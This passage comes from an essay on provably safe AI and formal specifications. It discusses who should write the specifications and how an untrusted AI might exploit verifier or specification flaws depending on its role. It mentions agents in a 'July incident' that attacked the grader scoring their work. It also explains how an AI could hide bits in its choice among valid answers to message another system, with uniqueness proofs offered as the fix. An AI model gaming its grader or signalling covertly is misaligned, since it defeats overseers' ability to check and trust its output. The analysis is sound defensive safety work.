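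Mathematicians face the first three risks but not the fourth. Kang and Kim point out that the Riemann zeta function is not deployed anywhere. An engineer's model may be wrong about a component of a real system, and an adversary can keep testing that system until they find the error.

Kang and Kim say that proofs can share everything except the match with reality. This is less true of the definitions than of the verifier and the formal system. A common library can define a number or a memory address, but "acceptable distance between a lift and the floor" may appear in only one specification.

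The weaknesses an untrusted AI can exploit depend on its role. If it only writes the proof, it has to find a fault in the verifier or the formal system, or exploit an existing error in the specification. If it also helps to write the specification, it can introduce an error itself. An AI that runs inside the finished system can look for behaviour that the model leaves out. The agents in the July incident were in this last role. They first attacked the grader that scored their work, which played a role similar to a verifier's.

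### Who should write the specification

Tegmark and Omohundro would have people write the specification with AI assistance, and Dalrymple and colleagues add that society should ideally decide collectively how much risk is acceptable. Setting the acceptable risk and writing the specification need different people. The public can reasonably decide how many deaths per year to tolerate from a new type of lift, but someone who knows the machinery has to turn that number into requirements for doors and brakes. An AI company that does both has an incentive to choose a risk level and a specification that its system can meet.

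Dalrymple's co-author expects AI assistants to suggest parts of the model, propose changes and find surprising consequences, but opposes full automation because the assistants may make mistakes or be misaligned. They want people to be able to audit the finished model. This division of work seems right, but how well it works depends largely on how the auditors use what the assistants produce.

An AI assistant's criticism is easier to trust than its approval. If it points out that "never 7" would let the water tank overflow, anyone who knows the tank can confirm the mistake, even if they distrust the assistant. People learn much less when it reports no mistakes, because it may have missed one.

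The specification may also have to limit how much choice it leaves to the AI. Suppose a railway asks an untrusted AI for a timetable that meets its safety rules, and 1,024 timetables do. The AI can hide ten bits of information in its choice of timetable, since 2^10 is 1,024. It might use these to send a message to another AI system that reads the timetable.

Dalrymple's co-author suggests requiring a proof that the answer is unique as well as correct. The railway could ask for the cheapest safe timetable and set a rule for breaking ties, so that only one timetable qualifies. The AI can then either supply it or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Where uniqueness is too difficult to prove, the co-author would accept a limit on how much information the AI's choice can convey. For many tasks, such as writing a letter or designing a building, people want the AI to choose among a vast number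 of acceptable answers, and a strict limit would remove much of the reason for asking it.
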